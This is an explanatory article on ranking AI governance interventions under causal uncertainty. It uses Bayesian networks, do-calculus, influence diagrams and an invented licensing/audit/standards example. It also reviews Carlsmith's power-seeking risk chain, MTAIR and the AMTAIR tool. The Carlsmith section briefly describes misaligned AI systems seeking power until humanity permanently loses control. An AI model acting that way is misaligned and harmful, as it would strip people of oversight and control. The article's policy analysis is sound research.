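# Ranking AI governance interventions when the causal structure is uncertain

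## The decision problem and the example used throughout

Ranking AI governance interventions means ordering the policies that a government or funder could adopt by how much harm each would prevent compared with doing nothing. One such policy is licensing the largest training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models), and another is requiring outside audits before a company deploys a model. The ranking is hard mainly because informed people disagree about what causes what. Some think danger grows with compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model. Others think it comes from careless engineering, and others think strict rules mostly push the work to developers whom no rules reach. A policy that looks excellent on one of these views can look useless or harmful on another. Statisticians and decision theorists have tools for choosing under this kind of disagreement,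 chiefly Bayesian networks, which turn a causal account into probabilities, and model averaging, which combines the results of several accounts.

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit already call for analysis of this sort. They ask developers of the most advanced systems to assess large-scale risks but leave the method largely open, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The researchers also find that most existing work on catastrophic AI risk consists of qualitative scenarios, which are difficult to use for prioritizing mitigations or comparing policies. Experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key numbers, and analysts tend to leave that disagreement in the narrative instead of putting probabilities on it.

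### What a ranking requires

A ranking requires a list of options, including "do nothing", and a list of outcomes people care about. It also requires a measure of loss, which assigns a number to how bad each outcome is, and a causal account of how each option changes the chances of each outcome. Most of the difficulty lies in the causal account, but the measure of loss also has problems that are easy to miss.

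Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had to build such a measure for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks on a five-point severity scale in a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The top of the scale, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues concede that these anchors may not be equivalent. For example, authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to a hundred million deaths than to one million. Anyone who ranks policies by a single number has also chosen how to equate different kinds of harm, even if they didn't state the choice.

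The same study also shows why ranking risks is not enough to rank policies. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments add no AI-specific safeguards. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. These figures are averages of what the experts believe, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and nobody has calibrated them against real frequencies. The panel expects mitigation to help, but its estimates compare outcomes with and without a whole package of measures, so a minister who can fund only one measure still needs to know which to choose.

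Options are easy to compare once we know the loss from each outcome and its probability under each option. The difficulty is in finding the probabilities. The expected loss of an option is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, and the option with the lowest expected loss is the best. For example, if a policy leaves a 10% chance of a harm that counts as 100 and a 90% chance of no harm, its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.

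### Causal graphs and Bayesian networks

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can directly change Y. X is then called a parent of Y. No chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables are in the diagram, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. If the only variables are licensing and harm, an arrow runs from licensing to harm. If the diagram also includes the number of large training runs, and licensing affects harm only by changing that number, that arrow is replaced by one from licensing to training runs and another from training runs to harm.

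The strong claims in such a diagram are easy to overlook because they are expressed by missing arrows. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey by the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, explains that an arrow means only that one variable may influence another, with the strength still to be determined, whereas leaving an arrow out means assuming zero influence. Leaving out the arrow from licensing to the activity of unregulated developers is therefore a substantive and quite contestable claim about how companies respond to rules.

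A Bayesian network is a graph without loops plus a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The practical gain is that nobody has to supply the whole joint distribution at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, but if no variable has more than two parents, each needs at most four numbers, so forty numbers are enough. Jackson and colleagues think this is particularly useful for AI harms with several stages, such as a cyberattack whose later steps can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Simpler risk models often treat the stages as independent. Forty careful judgements is still a lot to ask of experts, and Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from them.

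A Bayesian network, as a purely statistical model, describes which variables are associated. Kvisgaard and Pensar (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data*, explain that reading it causally also requires the arrows to match the real causal relations and the graph to include every common cause of any two variables in it. The second condition is more likely to fail in AI policy.

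### Observing and intervening

Suppose that audits are voluntary and that a researcher finds far fewer incidents among developers who had one than among developers who did not. Careful developers are more likely to volunteer for an audit, and they have fewer incidents anyway, so the gap would appear even if audits did nothing. The comparison therefore does not show that audits work or that a government should make them compulsory.

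The size of the error can be startling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with the same causal shape, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and suffer migraines, so that bananas look dangerous when they are harmless. Its numbers carry over to audits if one changes the labels (they are illustrative and estimate nothing about real developers). One developer in five is careless. Nine out of ten careless developers skip the audit, and so does one careful developer in ten. Incidents happen to 90% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones, audit or no audit. Among developers without an audit, the share with an incident is then

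$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.17}{0.26} \approx 65\%$$

and among audited developers the same calculation gives about 12%. On the face of it audits cut incidents by four-fifths. Now let the government require an audit of everyone. The developers are the same people with the same habits, a fifth of them careless, and the incident rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Had the government banned audits instead, the rate would also be 26%.

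The do-operator is notation for keeping these questions apart. P(incident | audit) is the probability of an incident at a developer that someone has observed to have an audit. P(incident | do(audit)) is the probability of an incident when someone sets the audit from outside. When the two differ, statisticians call the effect confounded, and *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) uses exactly that inequality as its definition. Pearl gives the operation a mechanical meaning. To compute the effect of do(X = x), delete whatever process normally determines X, fix X at x, and leave every other process alone. On the diagram this erases the arrows into X, and in the product formula it removes the factor for X. With K for carelessness, T for audit and H for incident, the audit network changes as follows:

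$$P(k, t, h) = P(k)\,P(t \mid k)\,P(h \mid k) \quad\longrightarrow\quad P(k, h \mid do(t)) = P(k)\,P(h \mid k)$$

The term linking carelessness to the choice of an audit has gone, and the spurious benefit has gone with it. A policy choice calls for this second kind of probability, so the expected loss of an option *a*, summed over outcomes *o* with losses L(*o*), is

$$EL(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a)) \times L(o)$$

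A government can set the rule requiring an audit but not the audit itself, since companies may comply badly or move. It therefore makes sense to apply the do-operator to the policy and draw compliance and evasion as its consequences, with their own arrows.

The audit problem also arises in other policy fields. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, discusses a job-training programme whose participants do well in the labour market. The training may have made them employable, in which case the agency should expand the programme, or people with good prospects may be the ones who sign up, in which case expansion would waste money. The possible error here is reverse causation, whereas in the audit case a common cause affects both variables, but the mistaken policy is much the same. The bias can also have the opposite sign. If a regulator audited the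 most worrying developers first, audits would seem to cause incidents.

More data of the same kind would not help. Pearl argues that associations alone never establish a causal claim, even with data on the entire population, because every causal conclusion rests on some untested causal assumption. He adds that a larger sample tends to reduce the influence of prior opinions about a parameter, but results stay sensitive to prior causal assumptions however large the sample is, so more evidence may not resolve disagreement. Choosing which developers must undergo an audit by lottery would avoid this problem, because chance, rather than a developer's carefulness, would determine who was audited.

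### Unknown numbers and unknown arrows

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the numbers in a network whose arrows are taken as given, while structural uncertainty means not knowing which variables and arrows belong in the network. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of energy modelling, gives the cost of a solar panel as an example of a parameter and the form of the function that describes what consumers want as an example of structure. In AI policy, the percentage by which audits reduce incidents is a parameter, while whether licensing drives training runs to unregulated developers at all is a question of structure.

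This distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because an arrow only permits an influence. A modeller could draw every arrow that anyone has ever proposed and treat the whole dispute as one about the arrows' strengths, some of which may be zero. The distinction is still useful because analysts rarely do that. They choose one graph and vary the numbers inside it, which can't reveal the effect of an arrow they left out. According to Kaptein, researchers doing causal studies usually pick the most likely structure and then proceed as if it were known, even when the evidence for it amounts to something like 60%.

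A medical example shows how much a model's structure can matter. Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010), in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, compared implanted heart defibrillators with drug treatment for patients at high risk of sudden cardiac death. Their main model had 59 unknown parameters, and standard methods could account for the uncertainty about those in the result. But the model also assumed that the risk of death stays constant after the age of 70. Several smooth curves fitted the recorded deaths about as well, then diverged at the oldest ages, where data were sparse and much of the long-run benefit was still to come. They built nine alternative models to examine this and other structural choices. They observed that health economists normally present results under several alternative assumptions without formally indicating how plausible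 each one is, so the decision-maker has to guess.

Causal graphs have a more basic problem than extrapolation. Kvisgaard and Pensar note that several structures will typically fit the same data almost equally well but rest on very different causal assumptions. Rival structures are the causal graphs that informed people consider possible for the same decision.

### Three policies and three rival structures

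The following example and its numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about real policies. The example is small so that readers can check it by hand.

A government can do nothing or adopt one of three options. Option A requires a license for the largest training runs. Option B requires an audit before any deployment. Option C imposes security standards and incident reporting on all developers. The example considers a single harm, which either happens within a fixed period or does not. The loss is 100 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so each option's expected loss is 100 times the probability of harm under that option. The example ignores what the policies cost.

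The government's advisers cannot agree on the causal graph, and they put forward three:

- In the compute graph, harm follows from large training runs. Licensing reduces the number of dangerous runs, and with it the harm.
- In the practice graph, harm follows from weak developer practice, whatever the size of the run. Audits catch much of it, and licensing hardly touches it.
- In the displacement graph, there is an extra arrow from licensing to the activity of unregulated developers. Licensing pushes large runs to them, and they are more dangerous hands.

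Each entry in the table is the expected loss of one option if one particular graph is correct. A Bayesian network with that graph would compute the same value for do(option).

| Option | Compute graph | Practice graph | Displacement graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A: license the largest training runs | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| B: require audits before deployment | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| C: security standards and incident reporting for all | 7 | 7 | 7 |

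The row for no action is constant because all the advisers agree that the present course carries a 10% chance of harm. They disagree only about what would change it. Option A has both the lowest and the highest numbers in the table. It cuts the chance of harm to 4% if the compute graph is right and raises it to 14% if the displacement graph is right. Option B lowers the chance of harm under every graph, though by very different amounts, and option C always lowers it by three percentage points. The best option is A under the compute graph, B under the practice graph and C under the displacement graph.

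## How a Bayesian network evaluates a policy

To calculate each entry in the loss table, an analyst picks the variable in the causal graph that the policy acts on, sets that variable's probabilities to what they would be under the policy, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Multiplying through the network then gives the probability of harm, which is used to calculate the expected loss.

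Take option A, and suppose the law forbids anyone to start a training run above a certain amount of compute without a license. In the compute graph only two variables matter: whether a large run takes place during the period, and whether harm follows. The advisers who favour this graph put the probability of a large run at 0.9 if the government does nothing and at 0.3 under licensing. They put the probability of harm at 0.11 with a run and 0.01 without one. This gives

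$$\text{No action: } 0.9 \times 0.11 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.10$$

$$\text{Option A: } 0.3 \times 0.11 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.04$$

With a loss of 100, these probabilities give the expected losses of 10 and 4 in the table. If *r* is the probability of a large run, expected loss under this graph is 1 + 10*r*, so cutting *r* by ten percentage points lowers expected loss by one unit.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The hard judgements are turning the legal text into the number 0.3 and assuming that 0.11 and 0.01 will be the same after the law as before it.

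### Replacing one factor of the product

When the government made audits compulsory in the earlier example, one factor dropped out of the product. The general rule, for a variable X_i fixed at the value x_i′, is the truncated factorisation:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(x_i')) = \begin{cases} \prod_{j \neq i} P(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j) & \text{if } x_i = x_i' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

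Summing this over every variable except harm leaves the probability of harm. Kvisgaard and Pensar add that estimating the remaining factors from observational data requires every common cause to appear in the data as well as in the diagram. This condition is hard to meet when the common cause is something like a developer's carefulness.

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, reaches the same formula by adding a parent of X_i to the diagram instead of deleting from it. This extra parent can be "idle" or "do(x_i′)". When it is idle, X_i follows its ordinary table, and otherwise X_i takes the value x_i′ with certainty. The effect of the intervention is then an ordinary conditional probability given the extra parent. This version suits policy work because the extra parent can be the policy, with "no action" replacing "idle".

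In a Bayesian network, an intervention can change only the variables downstream of its target. If an analyst believes that licensing would affect how much developers spend on safety, the network must include a path of arrows from licensing to that spending, or the calculation will show no change in it.

Causal networks also make it easier to evaluate packages of policies, because analysts can model two policies together by replacing two factors instead of one. Pearl points out that if analysts only attach a separate probability distribution to each action, they cannot derive the distribution under A and B together from the distributions under A and under B, so they would have to specify every combination in advance. Replacing two factors works for licensing plus audits if the two act on different variables. If both act on the same variable, someone still has to judge how they interact.

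### Policies that shift probabilities

Few policies fix a variable outright. In the compute graph, do(no large run) describes a ban that nobody evades, with an expected loss of 1, and no government can deliver that. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, discuss the same problem with smoking. Setting smoking to zero describes a world without cigarettes, whereas an actual law might cut smoking among people under 21 by 90%. To represent the law, they multiply the old probability of smoking by 0.1 for everyone under 21 and leave the other probabilities as they were. This is a soft intervention, and its formula has a new factor P* where the truncated factorisation has none:

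$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n; \text{policy}) = P^*(x_i \mid \text{new parents of } x_i) \prod_{j \neq i} P(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j)$$

The new factor can have different parents from the old one. In another of Correa and Bareinboim's examples, motivated students seek tutoring, and the school considers making it compulsory for students with low grades and unavailable to everyone else. This policy would replace the arrow from motivation to tutoring with one from grades to tutoring. An audit duty that applies only above a certain model size would have the same form.

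Statisticians have proposed many versions of this idea. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) lists five besides the one it adopts from Correa and Bareinboim. For continuous quantities, *SCOUT* (2026) separates interventions that shift the average from those that change the spread around it. For example, a tax on compute might make all runs somewhat smaller, while a safety standard might make developers' spending on safety more uniform without raising the average.

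Licensing in the compute graph is a soft intervention that moves *r* from 0.9 to 0.3. Those figures assume that the scheme works as planned. Eaton and Murphy, in *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, describe a simple way to drop that assumption. With probability φ the intervention succeeds and the new table applies, and with probability 1 − φ the old table still holds. The probability of a large run is then 0.3φ + 0.9(1 − φ), and the expected loss of A is 10 − 6φ. If the scheme has an even chance of working, A's expected loss is 7, the same as option C's. If the chance is below one in three, A also does worse than B. So even if the compute graph is right, A is the best choice only when licensing is more likely than not to work.

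A policy can also add a variable. A licensing law might create a review body, which the analyst would draw as a new node between the application for a license and the training run. If developers apply with probability 0.9 and the body approves one application in three, the probability of a run is again 0.3. But drawing the node makes it easier to see that the expected loss also depends on which applications the body approves. The calculation above kept the probability of harm from a run at 0.11, as if the reviewers chose at random. If they could spot the dangerous applications, so that the runs they approved caused harm only 5% of the time, the expected loss of A would be 2.2 instead of 4.

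In that case the law changes two tables, the one for runs and the one for harm given a run. Eaton and Murphy call this a "fat hand" intervention because it affects several variables at once. They tested the idea on measurements of proteins in cells that researchers had perturbed in various ways. Models that learned from the data which proteins each perturbation affected fitted better than models that assumed every perturbation was perfect. Legislators probably can't be sure what a statute acts on, just as biologists can't be sure what a chemical acts on.

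A Bayesian network can be hard to check against experience. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers the natural idea that an action counts as an intervention on a variable only if it changes that variable in the intended way and leaves the other relationships alone. The paper proves that this reading is circular. Any network that fits the observational data could not then be refuted, because whenever an action had an unexpected result, someone could say it was not a clean intervention. The same excuse would be available after a licensing law failed. A modeller can avoid it by writing down, before the law takes effect, which of the network's tables the law will change and which it will not.

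### Audits and displaced training runs

In the practice graph, harm depends on whether developers' practice is weak or strong. Weak practice has a probability of 0.6 today and leads to harm with probability 0.15, compared with 0.025 for strong practice. Option B has an arrow to practice, because auditors find problems and developers have to fix them before deployment. It reduces the probability of weak practice to 0.2:

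$$\text{No action: } 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.025 = 0.10$$

$$\text{Option B: } 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.025 = 0.05$$

The invariance assumption is questionable here because the calculation treats a developer that an auditor has pushed into strong practice as if it were as safe as one that got there by itself. If the converted developers, who account for 0.4 of the probability, still cause harm 8% of the time, the probability of harm under B is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.072. B's expected loss is then 7.2, slightly worse than C's 7, even under the graph that favours audits.

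The displacement graph requires a third possibility for large runs. A run can take place under regulation, take place with an unregulated developer, or not happen, and the probabilities of harm are 0.11, 0.21 and 0.01. With no action the probabilities of these cases are 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which gives the usual 0.10. Licensing changes them to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

$$\text{Option A: } 0.3 \times 0.11 + 0.5 \times 0.21 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.14$$

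Licensing lowers the probability of a regulated run by 0.6, and 0.5 of that moves to unregulated developers. If *u* is the amount that moves, the expected loss of A is 4 + 20*u*, which equals the compute graph's value of 4 when *u* = 0. A is worse than C when *u* exceeds 0.15, worse than B when it exceeds 0.2, and worse than doing nothing when it exceeds 0.3. On A, the advisers who defend the compute graph and those who defend the displacement graph therefore disagree only about the value of *u*. Varying the numbers in the compute graph would not have revealed this, because that graph does not contain *u*.

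### Adding the decision and the losses to the diagram

An influence diagram adds the government's choice and the loss of 100 to the network, which has so far left them out. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes such a diagram as a Bayesian network with decision variables and a utility function added, and traces the idea to work by Howard and Matheson in 1981. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) explains the convention that squares stand for decisions, circles for chance variables and diamonds for values. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the decision-maker will know the variable's value when choosing. If a government waits for a year of incident reports before deciding on audits, the diagram has an arrow from the reports to the audit decision.

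To solve the diagram for a single choice, the analyst sets the square to each option in turn, computes the expected value of the diamond, and compares the results. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) shows that ordinary Bayesian-network algorithms, exact or approximate, can compute these values.

Pearl had two objections to influence diagrams. The first was that users must foresee every action and give it a node. This is unworkable for an engineer who might replace any component of a circuit, but manageable for a government with four options. The second was that the method's founders refused to read the arrows causally, although practising analysts routinely did. A policy ranking needs the causal reading, because arrows that record only associations would reintroduce the confounding in the audit comparison.

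The ranking can depend on which losses and costs the diamond includes. The invented example ignores what policies cost. Suppose that audits (B) cost the equivalent of 3 units of loss and security standards (C) cost half a unit. Under the practice graph, B now scores 8 and C scores 7.5, so their order reverses without any change in beliefs about AI. In the loss table, B beats C by 2 units under the practice graph, so B stays ahead as long as it costs less than 2 units more than C. The same margin for A over C under the compute graph is 3 units.

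Other harms can be added in the same way. Licensing might entrench a few large companies, and a minister who cares about that would add another diamond. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that when there are several diamonds, the total utility is their sum. Summing is convenient, but it misses cases in which one harm makes another worse, unless the modeller builds a single value node that depends on both.

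The analyst also has to choose the objective. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* mentions conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, as an alternative to expected utility. Calculated over the worst 5% of cases, this measure can't rank the four options in the practice graph, even though it seems suited to catastrophes. Every option leaves at least a 5% chance of harm, so the worst 5% of cases all involve harm whatever the government does, and all four options score 100.

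### Large tables, feedback and correlated numbers

A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2<sup>*k*</sup> numbers. Three parents require 8 judgements and ten require 1,024, many of them about combinations no expert has considered. The usual shortcut, noisy-OR, assumes that each cause can produce the harm by itself and that the causes act independently, so ten parents need only about ten numbers. If weak security and a hostile buyer would each cause a leak with probability 0.1, noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 when both are present. But noisy-OR cannot represent a case where neither causes a leak alone and the two together nearly always do, and misuse of AI often requires several conditions at once.

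Another way to keep tables small is to allow each variable only two states. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks but warns that success-or-failure nodes leave out partial successes and interaction effects. It also warns that someone has to keep reviewing both the arrows and the numbers regularly, because the field changes so fast.

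A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent feedback. For example, an incident leads to public anger, anger to stricter rules, and stricter rules to fewer incidents. A law that tightens automatically when incidents rise would also create a loop, and Correa and Bareinboim's method requires that the network still have no loops after the intervention. Modellers get round this by making a copy of every variable for each year and letting one year's incidents influence the next year's rules. Ten variables over five years become fifty, with extra tables for the links between years. To avoid estimating each table separately, modellers usually use the same tables for every year, which is hard to defend when the technology changes from one year to the next.

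Simulation can handle feedback more freely. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) recommends that AI regulators use simulation, including models that follow many individual actors as they adapt. Paz values these models for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. Finding such consequences helps with drawing the graph, but ranking interventions still requires probabilities.

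The third difficulty concerns uncertain numbers that go up and down together. Suppose that the advisers are unsure of two entries in the compute graph. Licensing may leave the probability of a run at 0.1 or at 0.5, and a run may cause harm with probability 0.02 or 0.20, each with even odds. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.11. If the two uncertainties are independent, expected loss is still 4. But suppose that the world in which developers are hard to restrain is also the world in which their runs are dangerous. The probability of harm is then either

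$$0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.011 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.105$$

and the average is 0.058. A's expected loss rises from 4 to 5.8, although neither average has changed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest copulas for this purpose. A copula is a function that describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. Touzet and colleagues concede that the mathematics is advanced and that it can be hard to pick the right copula, and sparse data on AI harms will make it harder. It may be simpler to add a common parent, such as "developers are hard to control", at the price of larger tables.

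### Developers and states that respond

Each of these calculations replaces one or a few tables and keeps the others, but people may respond to a new law in ways that change those too. The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976 against the forecasting models of his day. Their equations summarised how households and firms had behaved under earlier policies, so they were a poor guide to behaviour under new ones. Under licensing, developers might split a large run into several that fall just below the threshold. If this raised the probability of harm given "no large run" from 0.01 to 0.05, A's expected loss under the compute graph would rise from 4 to 6.8, and it would lose almost all of its lead over C.

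Attackers also adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a risk model that treats phishing attempts as independent trials. The model underestimates the chance of an eventual breach because the attacker learns from the first hundred failures how to design the next attempt.

Paz goes further, arguing that regulated companies routinely move activities across borders or into less visible forms, so that harm turns up elsewhere. In his view, better risk models can't repair a method that treats risk as a fixed property of a system. His working paper bases this argument on complex systems theory and presents no measurements. The objection is fair to a network that leaves out adaptation, but less fair to Bayesian networks in general, because the displacement graph represents the movement Paz describes. The graph can't explain why 0.5 of the probability moves rather than 0.1, however. Someone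 has to supply that number from outside, and it may change as soon as the government alters the license fee.

Modellers use multi-agent influence diagrams to try to derive such numbers. Each agent has its own decision and utility nodes, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent would gain by deviating alone. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives a deterrence problem as an example. It first treats an adversary's aggression as a chance event with a given probability, then, in the multi-agent version, as a decision that depends on what the adversary wants and expects.

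*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) combines these diagrams with interventions. It adds a node for each variable's probability table and each agent's decision rule, with arrows showing which of them matter to an agent when it chooses its own rule. These arrows can then trace how a change in the law affects a developer's strategy. The central distinction is between pre-policy interventions, which come before agents choose their strategies, and post-policy interventions, which come after. "Policy" here means an agent's strategy. As *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines the terms, agents can adapt only to pre-policy interventions. A published law is pre-policy, while a surprise inspection is closer to post-policy.

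Licensing in the invented example gives very different results on the two readings. If developers keep to the strategies they had before the law, those who fail to get a license stop, and the expected loss is 4. If they can reconsider, each will move its run to an unregulated place whenever the run is worth more to it than the cost of moving. If five-sixths of the blocked runs move, the expected loss is 14. The government could lower *u* by making moving more expensive, and A would become the best option again if *u* fell below 0.15.

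Real interventions are often visible to some agents and hidden from others, as when a regulator tells only one company about a monitoring programme. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes that earlier work covered only interventions visible to all agents or to none, and extends the method to more complicated cases. It also shows how an agent can gain an advantage by committing before the others choose. A government might do this by writing the penalty for moving a run abroad into law.

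To do this, the modeller needs numbers for what each developer or state wants, which are hard to get, and has to assume that they pursue it more or less rationally. Calculating an equilibrium can't establish whether developers actually move in response to regulation, which is an empirical question. A game may also have several equilibria. The same law can then have a different expected loss in each, and somebody has to judge how likely each equilibrium is.

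## Networks and rankings built for AI so far

Researchers have built models of AI risk much larger than the three graphs in the invented example, and some use real data. Most estimate how likely a harm is or how much damage it would do. To compare policies, a model also needs a variable that each policy acts on and an estimate of how much the policy would change it. None of the networks in this section has been used to rank AI policies. One comes with a worked example of a single policy, and another could be extended to compare several.

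### Carlsmith's chain and the MTAIR map

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that many later models start from. He split the question into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation (65%).
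2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power to AI (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

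Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

As a Bayesian network, this is a single line of yes-or-no variables in which any "no" rules out the final outcome. It gives little guidance on policy. Because the answer is a product, halving any one of the six numbers halves the total, so a funder can't use the chain alone to choose between technical research (which would lower the third number) and work on deployment rules (which might lower the fourth). The funder also needs an estimate of how far the money would move each number. The chain also has no variable for who the developers are. If licensing pushed work to less careful developers, it might lower the second number and raise the fourth, but nothing in the chain would prompt an analyst to raise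 the fourth.

In 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) published a report covering disagreements that a single chain leaves out. Its members mapped the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate to one another, then put the map into software that can accept probabilities. This is closer to what a ranking needs, because people who disagree can find where on the map their views differ. But building such a map by hand is slow.

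### Extracting networks from texts

Meyer (2025) tried to automate this work with AMTAIR, a program that uses language models to turn an argument written in ordinary prose into a Bayesian network. The language model first lists the variables and arrows, which a person can check. The program then writes one question for every probability the network requires. The language model answers these questions using any numbers in the argument, and where there are none, it translates words such as "likely" into probabilities.

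When the text provides too little information, the program uses the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. If nothing is known about a yes-or-no variable, it assigns each answer a probability of 50%. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but 50% is a very high estimate for a rare catastrophe.

The program turned Carlsmith's report into a network with 23 variables and 29 arrows. Meyer puts the time at minutes, compared with perhaps days for experts working by hand. The network needed more than 100 probabilities. For example, the chance that developers deploy potentially misaligned systems is 0.90 if incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive, 0.75 with strong incentives alone, 0.60 with deception alone, and 0.30 with neither. Carlsmith's main argument has only six numbers, so the language model must have inferred many of the rest.

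Some of the published output fails simple checks. It puts the probability that humanity loses power to AI at 0.208 and the probability of catastrophe in that case at 0.95, which multiply to about 0.20, but it gives the overall probability of catastrophe as 0.05. The program seems to have attached a number to the wrong variable, since 0.208 is the product of Carlsmith's first three numbers, while the product of his first five is 0.054. A similar error appears in Meyer's textbook test case about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The output gives 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass, but the conditional probabilities imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.45 for wet grass. The program could easily catch these errors by recomputing the overall probability of each variable that has parents from the conditional probability tables.

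Meyer also tested how much an extraction depends on the reader. Two people with experience in formal logic independently did the extraction by hand for a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might add to existential risk. Each took four to six hours, while the program took less than two minutes. The two readers agreed almost perfectly on the core variables and how they were connected, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for instance on the chance of nuclear conflict if AI has compromised political decision-making.

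The test is very small, and Meyer reports no agreement statistic. It also compares two people, so it doesn't measure the program's accuracy. Meyer says that for Carlsmith's report the program's probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but gives no figures.

The agreement on structure is also weak evidence that the structure is correct, because both readers were recovering the same two authors' causal account. The advisers in the invented example would presumably agree about which arrows each of them had drawn but still disagree about which causal links exist.

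A gap of 30 points can easily change how policies rank. In the practice graph, the probability that developers' practice is weak is 0.2 under audits (option B). If another reader of the same evidence put it at 0.5, B's expected loss would rise from 5 to 8.75, and B would rank below security standards (option C), whose expected loss is 7.

### One policy in AMTAIR: certification before deployment

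Meyer's example policy requires developers to obtain a safety certificate before they deploy a system. Without the policy, a misaligned system has a 0.7 probability of being deployed. With it, the probability is between 0.1 and 0.2, and existential risk falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

If risk is proportional to the probability of deployment and nothing else changes, the arithmetic is

$$5\% \times \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5\% \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 1.4\%$$

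so 1.2% is within the range. The inputs are less clear. Meyer assumes that certification is 80–90% effective, on the basis of unnamed regulations in other fields. If that means it stops 80–90% of the dangerous deployments that would otherwise happen, the probability should fall from 0.7 to between 0.07 and 0.14, and the risk to between 0.5% and 1%. Meyer's figures instead imply that 80–90% of all misaligned systems stay undeployed, including the 30% that nobody would have deployed anyway.

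These numbers illustrate a planned capability. Meyer introduces the policy tools by listing what "an ideal implementation would support", and the 1.2% did not come from running the program. In the network extracted from Carlsmith, 0.7 is the overall probability of deployment, and the variables that point to deployment are incentives and deception, not misalignment. An analyst would therefore have to decide which table the certificate changes before running the program.

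The proportional calculation also assumes that every route to catastrophe passes through the decision to deploy. Suppose one of the five percentage points comes from systems that are stolen or cause harm inside the company before release. If certification lowers the probability of deployment to 0.15, the remaining risk is 1% + 4% × 0.15/0.7, or about 1.9%. If all five points depended on deployment, it would be about 1.1%. If some developers responded by deploying from countries without the rule, the risk would be higher still.

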